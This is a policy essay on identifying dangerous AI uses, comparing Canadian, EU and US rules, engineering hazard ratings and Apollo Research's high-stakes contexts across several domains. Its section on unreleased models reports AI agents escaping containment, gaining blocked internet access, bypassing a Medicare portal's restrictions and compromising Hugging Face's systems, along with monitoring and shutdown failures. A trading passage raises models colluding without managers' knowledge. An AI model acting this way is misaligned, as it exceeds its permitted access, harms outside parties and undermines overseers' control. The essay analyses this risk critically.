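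Dietterich's example is face recognition. In 15 deployments at public events, police in South Wales caught 234 people with outstanding warrants but also had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alarms were wrong. A police force could cope with that by having people check every alarm and look for patterns in the errors. An officer whose body camera raises the same alarm during an armed confrontation has no time to check. His rule would therefore allow the first use and forbid the second, even if the software is identical.

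The rule is harder to apply to a new system. A carrier crew can be judged on hundreds of thousands of landings, whereas an organisation that has just adopted AI has no record to judge its reliability by. Some organisations learn only after a disaster. Dietterich notes, citing the writer Paul Scharre, that the US Navy adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers after one of them, the Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone on board. Perrow's warning about safeguards applies to another of Dietterich's proposals, an AI that monitors its human team for complacency and can halt operations. Such a monitor might detect that a crew is tired, but it would also add a component that could fail at the wrong moment.

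### Do the conditions occur together?

The combination matters more if it occurs often. If each condition held in 20% of deployments, independently of the others, all three would hold in only eight of every 1,000. If the conditions shared a cause, they would occur together more often.

Secrecy plausibly makes these conditions occur together. In Just Security, Deeks writes that national security decisions are among the most consequential a government makes but often the least transparent. She adds that secrecy can encourage sloppiness and groupthink, which would lead to more errors. Secrecy also keeps outsiders away, so errors take longer to detect, and officials who expect nobody to find out face fewer of the consequences. Much secret government work involves force, so the harm is often permanent.

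Victims' lack of power could have similar effects in civilian life. People who cannot afford a lawyer are less likely to expose an error or hold anyone responsible for it, and because they have fewer savings, they are more likely to lose a home while they wait for a refund. Companies can also pass risks on to the public, as Perrow describes. In his example, a large reinsurance company found that it earned more by moving premiums between currencies than by inspecting property, so it cut its inspection staff. The remaining inspectors approved riskier buildings, and the public suffered more fires and explosions.

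Oversight can also weaken because disasters are rare. Suppose that skipping a check creates a 2% chance of disaster each year. After ten years, about 82% of the organisations that skip it will have had no disaster, and their managers may conclude that the check was unnecessary. Sociologists call this the normalisation of deviance, a term that comes from a study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that this is now happening in AI development. Managers get more warning from frequent small errors, so this process would tend to weaken oversight most where failures are rare and severe.

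Fear of a catastrophe may have the opposite effect, as the record of nuclear weapons and some of Anthropic's data on AI agents suggest. Claude scored groups of similar agent actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent worked. Few groups scored high on both, and many of the riskiest were probably security tests. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy. Customers seem to let agents work independently mostly when little can go wrong.

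The same data give some reason for concern, because people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where errors are probably harder to spot. Anthropic left out groups of actions that too few customers had performed, which could include an unusual and dangerous use. The scores also do not measure anyone's incentives, so they cannot show how often all three conditions hold.

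Lists of disasters are a poor guide to how often weak oversight and irreversible consequences occur together. Suppose that, of 1,000 deployments, 20% have weak oversight and, independently, 20% could do irreversible harm. Both conditions then hold in 40 deployments and exactly one in 320. If half of the 40 and 5% of the 320 end in a disaster that makes the news, the public will hear of 36 disasters. Both conditions are present in 20 of these, or 56%, but in only 4% of all deployments. The combination is dangerous in this example, but someone who knew only about the disasters would wrongly conclude that the two conditions usually occur together.

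Perrow makes a similar complaint about accident investigations. When investigators find conditions A and B at a plant that exploded, they blame A and B, but nobody examines the plants that had both and did not explode. After the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed at least 4,000 people, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was as deadly, because other conditions were missing, such as a large population living nearby without any warning.

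Hindsight adds to the problem. About eight months after Bhopal, gas escaped from another Union Carbide plant, in West Virginia. Federal inspectors had declared the plant very safe shortly before the leak, but afterwards they returned and called it an accident waiting to happen. Perrow's own classification may have the same fault, because he admits, in a passage that Leveson and colleagues quote, that he may have judged how tightly coupled some systems were partly from how often they had accidents. Secrecy biases the record the other way, because failures in classified programmes, where the conditions may coincide most often, seldom become public.

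A better test would be to sample AI deployments at random before their outcomes were known, with security-cleared auditors assessing the secret ones. Separate teams would rate oversight, incentives and reversibility without seeing one another's scores. If weak oversight were no more common among irreversible uses than among reversible ones, those two conditions would not tend to occur together, even if many disasters had involved both.

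## How existing rules identify dangerous uses

Regulators have to decide which uses of AI are dangerous without waiting for a random sample of deployments. Several already collect facts about a use, apply a rule to them and assign a rating that determines which safeguards the use needs. Engineers have rated hazards in a similar way for decades. Each of these schemes measures at least one of three factors: weak oversight, distorted incentives and irreversible consequences, although nobody designed the schemes around them.

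### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire before they use software to make or support a decision about a client, such as someone applying for a benefit. The questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions on risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 on mitigation, worth up to 77.

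The risk questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the type of decision, its impact and the data. The 20 questions on impact cover rights, health, money, the environment, how long a decision lasts and how reversible it is. They are worth up to 52 points, slightly less than the 55 for data. The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, which includes audit trails and a way for clients to challenge decisions.

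A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points subtracts 15% from its risk score; otherwise the score stays the same. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. The duties in this table come from the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Level | Score | Who decides | Expert review | Approval |
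|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | Software may decide alone | None | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | Software may decide alone | At least one expert | None |
| III (high) | 51–75% | A person makes the final decision | At least one expert | Deputy head |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | A person makes the final decision | At least two experts | Treasury Board |

The deputy head is the department's most senior official, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers. From Level II up, the department must also explain each refusal to the client. At the top two levels, it needs a plan to continue the service if the system is unavailable.

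The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025. According to its *Progress on AI in government*, the changes strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. Its November 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept the requirements for a human decision and for approvals at the top two levels. It also proposed that departments record complaints and human overrides. These records could show where human review is only nominal, because a reviewer who never overrides a system that attracts many complaints is probably not checking much.

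The deduction for mitigation can lower a system's level. A system with 145 risk points scores 86%, which is Level IV. If the department earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the score falls to 73%, so the system drops to Level III and no longer needs ministers' approval or a second expert. With 61 mitigation points, it would stay at Level IV. The questionnaire therefore measures oversight, but safeguards affect the result only if their combined score reaches a threshold, so good privacy protection can make up for a poor appeals process.

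An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* distinguished impact levels by reversibility and duration. It described the effects of decisions with little impact as "reversible and brief" and those of decisions with a very high impact as "irreversible and perpetual". The current text also considers other factors, including the context and the risk from the data.

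The earlier wording emphasized irreversibility more than the scoring did. Impact questions were then worth 42 of 126 points, so a system with the maximum impact score and no other points would have reached 33%, which is Level II. Today it would reach 31%, also Level II. A real system with such severe effects would probably score points elsewhere too, for instance for using personal data, but the scoring does not guarantee a high level for an irreversible decision.

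Not knowing the answer to a question also lowers the score, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to "select the lowest score option" in that case. A department that is unsure whether it could reverse a decision therefore answers as if the risk were low. Sunstein's precautionary principle for irreversible harm instead treats such uncertainty as a reason for caution.

Departments fill in their own questionnaires, and a low score means fewer duties, so they have a reason to choose favourable answers. Doing so is riskier because they must publish the results. They must also consult their lawyers at the concept stage. That requirement addresses one of the main failures in Robodebt, although legal advice would have helped there only if ministers had been willing to act on it.

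The questionnaire partly covers motive, because departments have to say why they are automating and what they expect to gain. But a department could truthfully answer "to recover overpaid benefits" without revealing that each false debt would count towards a savings target.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that having an official make the final decision does not exempt a system from the directive. This closes a loophole, since human reviewers often accept a machine's output. In 2021 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat excluded national security systems from the directive, citing a wider policy on digital services. The 2023 version omits the sentence excluding these systems but still applies only to institutions covered by the same policy.

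### The EU's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act classifies two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is AI in products that already need a safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The second is AI for uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. Companies that supply high-risk systems must, among other duties, manage the risks, keep logs and design the systems so that people can oversee them.

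The European Commission can add a use to the list if it falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already there. The EU AI Act's *Article 7* sets out 11 criteria for this comparison:

- the system's intended purpose
- how widely people use it or are likely to
- the kind and amount of data it processes
- how autonomously it acts, and whether a person can override it
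- whether it has already caused harm or serious concern
- how intense the harm could be, and how many people or which groups it could affect
- how far people depend on the outcome, especially if they cannot opt out
- whether they are vulnerable or have much less power than the deployer
- how easily somebody can correct or reverse the outcome
- how large and likely the benefits are
- whether EU law already provides effective redress and prevention

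The criteria have no weights or scores, and the Commission has some discretion in applying them. They include whether a human can override the system, which covers oversight, and whether its effects can be corrected, which covers irreversibility. None covers incentives directly. The closest is the imbalance of power, since people with little power are less able to hold a deployer accountable for its errors. This is an imperfect proxy, because a hospital, for example, has far more power than its patients and may still have strong reasons to avoid harming them.

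The criterion on redress excludes claims for damages, so a supplier cannot argue that its system is low-risk because victims could sue. That makes sense for a death, which damages do not undo. But damages also affect how much of the harm a deployer expects to pay for, so the criterion omits one of the few facts that would help measure incentives.

Under Article 7, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The article gives no reason for this rule, but a good one is that harm can remain after an error is corrected. A patient may recover from a wrong diagnosis only after months of illness, and correcting a person's file does not give them back a job that has gone to someone else. A fixed rule also prevents suppliers from arguing in each case that an appeal or an apology would undo the harm.

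However, the rule makes the criterion much less useful for comparing uses. Only uses that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights can join the list, so the relevant harms of every candidate count as not easily reversible. An unlawful refusal of benefits that an office corrects the next day is classed the same way as a fatal medical error. The Commission can still distinguish the two by the intensity of the harm.

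Under the criterion on past harm, weak oversight can also make a use look safer than it is, because the Commission will find few reports of errors that nobody records. Its first review of the list drew partly on databases of AI incidents, which also miss errors that nobody reports. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that the Commission had missed its August 2025 deadline for that review. The review, published as the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), noted that many member states saw no need to change the high-risk list yet. They were still working out what the existing entries meant, and the rules for those systems did not yet apply.

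Those rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market by the relevant date stays exempt unless its design changes significantly. Suppliers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The exemption gives a private supplier a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid major changes, even ones that would make the system safer.

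The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and according to the act's preamble, international law is the better framework for military AI. A European version of Lavender would therefore fall outside the act, while software that ranks job applicants is on the high-risk list. A government's own military rules might be stricter than the act, but the act does not require them to be.

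### High-impact AI in US agencies

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, issued memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum replaced two earlier categories, rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, with one called high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition covers effects on civil rights, privacy, health, critical infrastructure, strategic assets such as classified information, and access to housing, jobs, credit and government services.

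OMB also lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, though an agency can document why a particular use is not. Agencies must test high-impact AI and assess its effects before using it. They must then monitor it, train the staff who operate it, ensure human oversight and give people a way to appeal. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system.

The definition comes closest to addressing oversight in the words "principal basis", which are open to interpretation. CMS could argue that in WISeR the reviewing clinician's judgement is the principal basis for a refusal. But if clinicians nearly always agree with the AI, the AI is effectively deciding. Settling this would require data on how often clinicians disagree with the AI, and especially on whether they catch incorrect refusals.

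The definition does not depend on whether anyone can reverse the effect. A wrongly delayed payment and a wrongly denied operation may both count as significant, and agencies then have the same basic duties for both. The definition also leaves out who gains from errors.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system, in writing, if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The first ground is reasonable because a slow human check may be dangerous in an emergency. The second lets an agency weigh its own needs against risks to others, and the agency's own official decides. Agencies must report waivers to OMB and review them every year, which provides some outside control.

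Small, temporary pilots can also be exempt. This exemption is consistent with the argument for trials, except where the first few errors could kill someone. The memorandum does not apply to AI in national security systems, so it does not cover the chatbot's use in a classified report about a Chinese ship or the Maven command system.

The federal inventory published in December 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses. Under the two earlier categories, agencies had labelled 227 of them, about 13%, as affecting rights or safety. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies did not have to list their individual uses, so the 13% is only the share that civilian agencies considered consequential. It is weak evidence of how much of the government's AI could cause irreversible harm.

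### How engineers rate hazards

Carmakers rate a hazard by how bad the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and whether people could avoid the harm. ISO 26262, the international standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls these severity (from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). Exposure covers driving situations, such as being on a wet road, and not the probability that a part such as the brakes fails.

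A table turns the three ratings into one of four safety levels, from A to D, the strictest, or into a finding that ordinary quality management is enough. When no rating is zero, the table gives the same result as adding the numbers. A total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Suppose a fault could kill (S3) in a very common situation (E4), and fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm (C3). The total is 10, so the level is D. If at least 99% could avoid it (C1), the total falls to 8 and the level to B.

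Controllability is a more practical measure of oversight than anything in the government schemes, because it depends on whether people can act in time. An agency could test what share of its reviewers would stop a wrong decision before it took effect. But a driver has a strong reason to avoid a crash, since he is in the car. The ability to stop an error is less reassuring when a contractor reviews its own refusals, because it doesn't have the same reason to act.

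Engineers in many industries use failure mode and effects analysis, which scores detection separately from severity and occurrence. A team lists the ways a product or process could fail and rates each from 1 to 10 on all three. A detection score of 1 means existing checks will almost certainly catch the problem, and 10 means they almost certainly will not. In the traditional method, the team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and deals first with the failures that have the highest numbers.

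Suppose one failure could kill but rarely happens, and another causes a minor annoyance almost constantly. Existing checks are equally likely to catch either:

severity 10 × occurrence 2 × detection 5 = 100

severity 2 × occurrence 10 × detection 5 = 100

The method gives them the same priority, although few people would be indifferent between them. Equal scores would be defensible if the expected harm were equal, but the scores do not establish that, because the method multiplies ranks as if they were amounts. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily five times as bad.

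Risk priority numbers can hide large differences in expected harm, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the annoyance happens once in ten uses, for an occurrence score of 10, and the fatal failure happens once in 100,000, for a score of 2. If the annoyance does 100 units of harm and the fatal failure does 10 million, the expected harm per use is 10 for the annoyance and 100 for the fatal failure. If the fatal failure does only 100,000 units, its expected harm is 1, a tenth of the annoyance's. The risk priority numbers are the same in both cases.

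The loss formula in the discussion of combined conditions also multiplies its terms, but these are amounts, such as errors per year and days until detection, so the criticism does not apply in the same way. Poor estimates would still make its results unreliable. In 2019, American and German car industry bodies replaced the multiplied score in their joint handbook with a table of priorities that gives most weight to severity. A regulator could similarly set a minimum level for any use that may cause irreversible harm, however well it scores otherwise.

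Both engineering methods treat irreversibility mainly as part of severity. This works well enough for deaths and injuries. But a failure that permanently exposes a patient's records could get a modest severity score if the team considers only physical harm.

### Apollo Research's high-stakes contexts

Engineers usually know what a part is supposed to do and how it can fail, but researchers do not agree on which abilities would make a general-purpose AI model dangerous. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore recommend first judging the setting in which a model is used. They study loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system and the harm is large enough to count as a national emergency.

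They call a deployment domain a "deployment context", and they draw the contrast between transcribing a military's archive and helping it choose targets. A context is high-stakes if a malfunction there would probably have severe effects, and if features such as complexity and limited time to respond make failures likely to spread before people can stop them. The second condition comes from Perrow's work on accidents. Malfunctions in such contexts are more harmful, but not necessarily more likely.

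Stix and colleagues give critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development as examples of dangerous uses. An AI that helps run a power grid could cause widespread blackouts, and one that coordinates military forces could escalate a conflict. They include AI research because systems that speed up their own development might become much more capable before anyone had tested them. They would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

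The evidence for the list is thin. Stix and colleagues reviewed 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough to plot by severity and persistence, meaning how hard it would be to interrupt the harm. They cite two scenarios involving infrastructure and two involving the military, and three of these four come from the same publication. The scenarios show what researchers worry about, not how likely it is. The argument for listing AI research rests on the attention the subject gets and the incentives to use AI there.

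The case for looking at the setting is stronger, because a government can find out that a system controls a dam without first settling which abilities make an AI dangerous. A rule based on capabilities would need agreement on which abilities matter, what they consist of and how much of each is too much, and Stix and colleagues find no such agreement. Researchers dispute, for example, whether an AI would have to copy itself to escape control. Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends on whether a model can do an entry-level researcher's job, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much AI has accelerated progress. Several abilities that are harmless separately may also be dangerous together.

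But the danger depends on a system's capabilities as well as its setting. On a power company's network, a model that can write and run code is more dangerous than one that can only summarise maintenance reports. A setting is also harder to define for an agent that moves between tasks. Stix and colleagues present their approach as a complement to testing capabilities, and they add two further controls, which limit a system's affordances and permissions to what the task needs. Affordances are the tools and access that let a system affect the world, such as an email account. Permissions determine what it may do with them, such as reading messages but not sending any.

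The definition focuses on cases where people have limited time to respond, so it would probably miss Robodebt, which the government had years to stop. It is less suited to cases where people could act but had reasons not to.

### What the schemes measure

No scheme measures all three conditions well, and none measures incentives directly.

| Scheme | Oversight | Incentives | Irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
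| Canada's assessment | Safeguards, through the 15% deduction | Reasons for automating, but not who gains from errors | A small part of the score |
| EU AI Act, Article 7 | Human override and existing redress | Imbalance of power, as a proxy | Yes, but harms to health, safety and rights all count as hard to reverse |
| US high-impact AI | Whether the output is a principal basis for the decision | No | No |
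| ISO 26262 | Whether people could avoid the harm | No | Only as part of severity |
| Failure mode analysis | Whether checks would catch the failure | No | Only as part of severity |
| Apollo Research | Complexity and time to respond | No | Failures that spread before people can stop them |

Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic incentives to push AI into high-stakes settings with broader permissions, but they do not use a particular deployer's incentives to rate its use of AI.

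The omission has practical reasons. Engineers cannot count motives the way they count brake failures, and a department is unlikely to report that it would profit from its own mistakes. Some incentives are documented, however, such as the contractors' stake in refusals under WISeR's published payment rules. A questionnaire could require the deployer to attach its contracts and savings targets, state who bears the loss when the system errs in each direction, and estimate what share of victims would ever find out about the error.

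## Applying the test to five domains

Outsiders cannot make a deployer fill in such a questionnaire, but they can often piece together rough answers from laws, contracts, incident reports and journalism. They could proceed as follows:

1. Name the setting and the task.
2. Trace one plausible error from the AI's output to the people it harms.
3. Estimate the detection time and compare it with how fast the harm happens.
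4. Ask who gains from using the AI and who pays for the error.
5. Ask what anyone could restore afterwards, and how soon.

The answers lead to a rating for each condition, and a high rating is always bad.

| Rating | Weak oversight | Distorted incentives | Irreversible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Somebody usually stops the error before it does much harm | Those who decide bear most of the harm | Money or a corrected decision makes up for nearly all of it in time |
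| Medium | Somebody often stops it, but with little time or little independent information | They bear some of the harm | Most victims recover, but some losses are permanent |
| High | The error usually continues until it has done its harm | They bear little of the harm, or profit from it | The typical victim dies or suffers another permanent loss |

Each rating also needs a level of confidence, which is low if a single new document could change the rating. The test works only with errors that have happened or could easily happen, because someone who traces the worst error imaginable will rate irreversibility high in almost every domain.

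### Nuclear command

The task is to interpret possible signs of a missile attack. Satellites and radars already detect and track launches with partly automated software, and human operators judge what the results mean. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how AI could help these operators. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit is examining software that would combine satellite, radar and other data. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. AI could also recognise a faulty sensor, which matters because technical failures have caused several false alarms.

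It is unclear how much of this is in use. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, think nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. But AI can affect a nuclear decision without being part of the warning system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* points out that AI already supports intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, all of which can influence how leaders interpret a warning.

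On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected from clouds as five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he doubted that a real attack would begin with only five. Agahi warns that an AI may lack the political and military context behind that judgment. It might also merge the satellite signal with reports of troop movements into one confident assessment, and the officer who received the assessment might not realize that it depended on a single sensor.

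A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. A president who wanted to launch before it landed might have less than ten minutes to decide. A false alarm would become obvious when no missile arrived, but the president might already have launched by then.

AI could still make the warning system safer overall. Suppose the system raises one false alarm a year, never misses an attack, and the chance of an attack in any year is one in 1,000. An alarm is then false about 99.9% of the time. If AI reduces false alarms to one every 50 years, an alarm is still false about 95% of the time. The risk of acting on a false alarm falls unless officers become more than 50 times as likely to believe one. For example, officers who now believe one false alarm in 1,000 might come to believe more than one in 20 because false alarms had become so rare.

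Governments have concentrated on the decision to launch. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement. Congress soon adopted a similar policy in the annual defence act. Under U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The section sets no procedure or penalty.

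A stricter law may follow. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft act that would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets and that it might not pass. In November, President Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a US official quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement covers far more than nuclear weapons, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

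A president who launched missiles because of a false warning would not break any of these commitments, because a human would have made the decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative therefore argues that human control is not enough if leaders depend on AI assessments or have no time to decide without them. In September 2026 it called on all nuclear states to conduct fail-safe reviews, independent and periodic checks for ways nuclear weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. Reviewers could no longer assume that the systems they check behave largely as designed. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. Reviewers could, for example, replay recorded false alarms to officers with and without an AI assessment, and count how often the officers believed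 the alarms.

Oversight rates medium, with low confidence. Radar can contradict a satellite warning, and people have caught every known false alarm before anyone launched a weapon. But they have only minutes to do so, and outsiders cannot inspect the warning software. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes how cooperation has weakened since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February. The treaty never covered warning software, though, so its expiry has little effect on this rating.

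Incentives rate low, with medium confidence, because leaders who started a nuclear war by mistake would probably lose their country and perhaps their lives. Irreversibility rates high, with high confidence.

### AI developers' unreleased models

AI developers internally use models that are not yet available to the public. These models act as agents that do research and programming, can run code, and may have access to the company's own systems. An agent could plausibly enter a system without permission to complete its task, since this happened several times in 2026.

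On 20 September a research model in training at OpenAI gained limited internet access that the company had tried to block. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

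OpenAI had set itself a stricter standard in August. Its monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff should pause the run if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company therefore noticed the September error quickly but took nearly three hours to stop it, although its standard allowed only one.

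Earlier incidents harmed outsiders. In June, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and the authorities didn't learn of it until September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patient records. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring had not covered every model with access to tools. Staff also struggled to keep up with data from several fast evaluations running at once, according to Reuters reporting carried by Shepparton News.

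Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to other systems during testing, after the company accidentally gave them internet access.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, explains the safeguards the company has since adopted. These depend on whether a model is in research, in use by staff, or available to the public, and a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes the safeguards in detail. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think current training methods can prevent harm on their own. Once staff use a model for ordinary work,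 it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so isolation offers much less protection.

A central control can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If this control had existed in September and staff had given the order as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the run would have stopped after about 19 minutes. If they had taken the full 30 minutes to decide, it would have stopped after about 46 minutes. So the human decision to stop a run is now probably the slowest part of the process.

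Some weaknesses remain. In October METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI wants a written safety case, a structured argument from evidence, before it continues any major training run. But its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an aspiration and says such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

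Internal use can also reveal failures before the public encounters them, a benefit that the ratings do not capture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a limited group of staff found failures in a new model that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access.

The incentives are mixed. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. A company that uses it could do only about 83% as much training as a rival with the same budget that doesn't. Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down. It may have been right, but a company that pauses still risks losing ground to one that doesn't. But OpenAI did pause, and it bears some of the harm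 from the breach at Hugging Face, which led to a Senate investigation and put OpenAI's own systems at risk, though outsiders bear the rest.

Outside checks are mostly voluntary. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The hiring deadline does not establish what the auditors will be allowed to see or publish. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company protects models covered by the EU's AI Act. A second set of rules sometimes goes beyond current law, and OpenAI can presumably change those parts itself.

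The AI Act's coverage of internal use is disputed. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026), some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers the companies' testing. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But under its preamble, purely internal use is exempt only if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. An unreleased model that writes the code for a product on sale arguably fails the first condition, and one that breaks into a health ministry's website may fail the second. The preamble is not binding in the way the articles are, so a court may have to decide.

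Oversight and incentives both rate medium, with medium confidence. Oversight would have rated high before July, when some models with tools still ran unmonitored. Irreversibility rates medium, with low confidence. A company can replace stolen passwords and rebuild a compromised system, but it cannot recall copied data, and an agent that copied a model's weights outside the company might cause an irreversible loss.

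### Securities trading

Trading firms let software send orders to an exchange without a person approving each one. The software could plausibly send a stream of unintended orders. The best-known example occurred at the American broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 and involved ordinary automation rather than AI.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in a 2013 order. A technician had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that routed Knight's orders, but not the eighth. When trading opened, that server ran an old function that Knight had stopped using years before. The function did not track which orders it had already filled, so it kept sending more. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute, so stopping the fault after five minutes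 might have saved the firm around $400 million.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers fail too. Knight had a strong reason to prevent all this because the losses were its own, so good incentives evidently do not guarantee good checks.

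The harm was mostly financial, and Knight's shareholders bore most of it. Investors rescued the firm with $400 million, and it merged with a competitor the next year. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved by at least 30%. Cancelling a trade returns both sides to where they were, but it can hurt a buyer who has already resold the shares, because the resale still stands. Exchanges therefore cancel trades only when the price was clearly wrong, and they normally require firms to ask within 30 minutes.

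Trading halts work earlier. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell and recovered within minutes. A five-second automatic pause in the main futures market gave buyers time to return, and prices soon began to rise. Since 2013, American exchanges have limited how far a share can move from its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the limit is 5%. If trading is stuck at the limit for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses it for five minutes. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 halts the whole market for 15 minutes.

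Such halts would have stopped only part of Knight's losses. According to the SEC, Knight's trades contributed to a price move of more than 5% in 75 of the 154 stocks. In the other 79, a 5% limit might have done nothing while Knight kept buying and selling. This is why the SEC also requires brokers to check orders before they are sent and block any that exceed preset financial limits. Knight was the first firm it punished for breaking that rule.

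AI could create problems that these safeguards were not built for. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described several in *Financial Stability in Focus* in April 2025. If many firms rely on similar models, the models may all sell at the same time. A model might also learn that it earns more in a crisis and act to make one more likely, or collude with other models without its managers knowing. The committee was describing what could happen, and firms still seem to keep people involved. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, only 2% of the uses of AI that firms reported were fully autonomous. That figure covers banking and insurance as well, so the share in trading may be higher.

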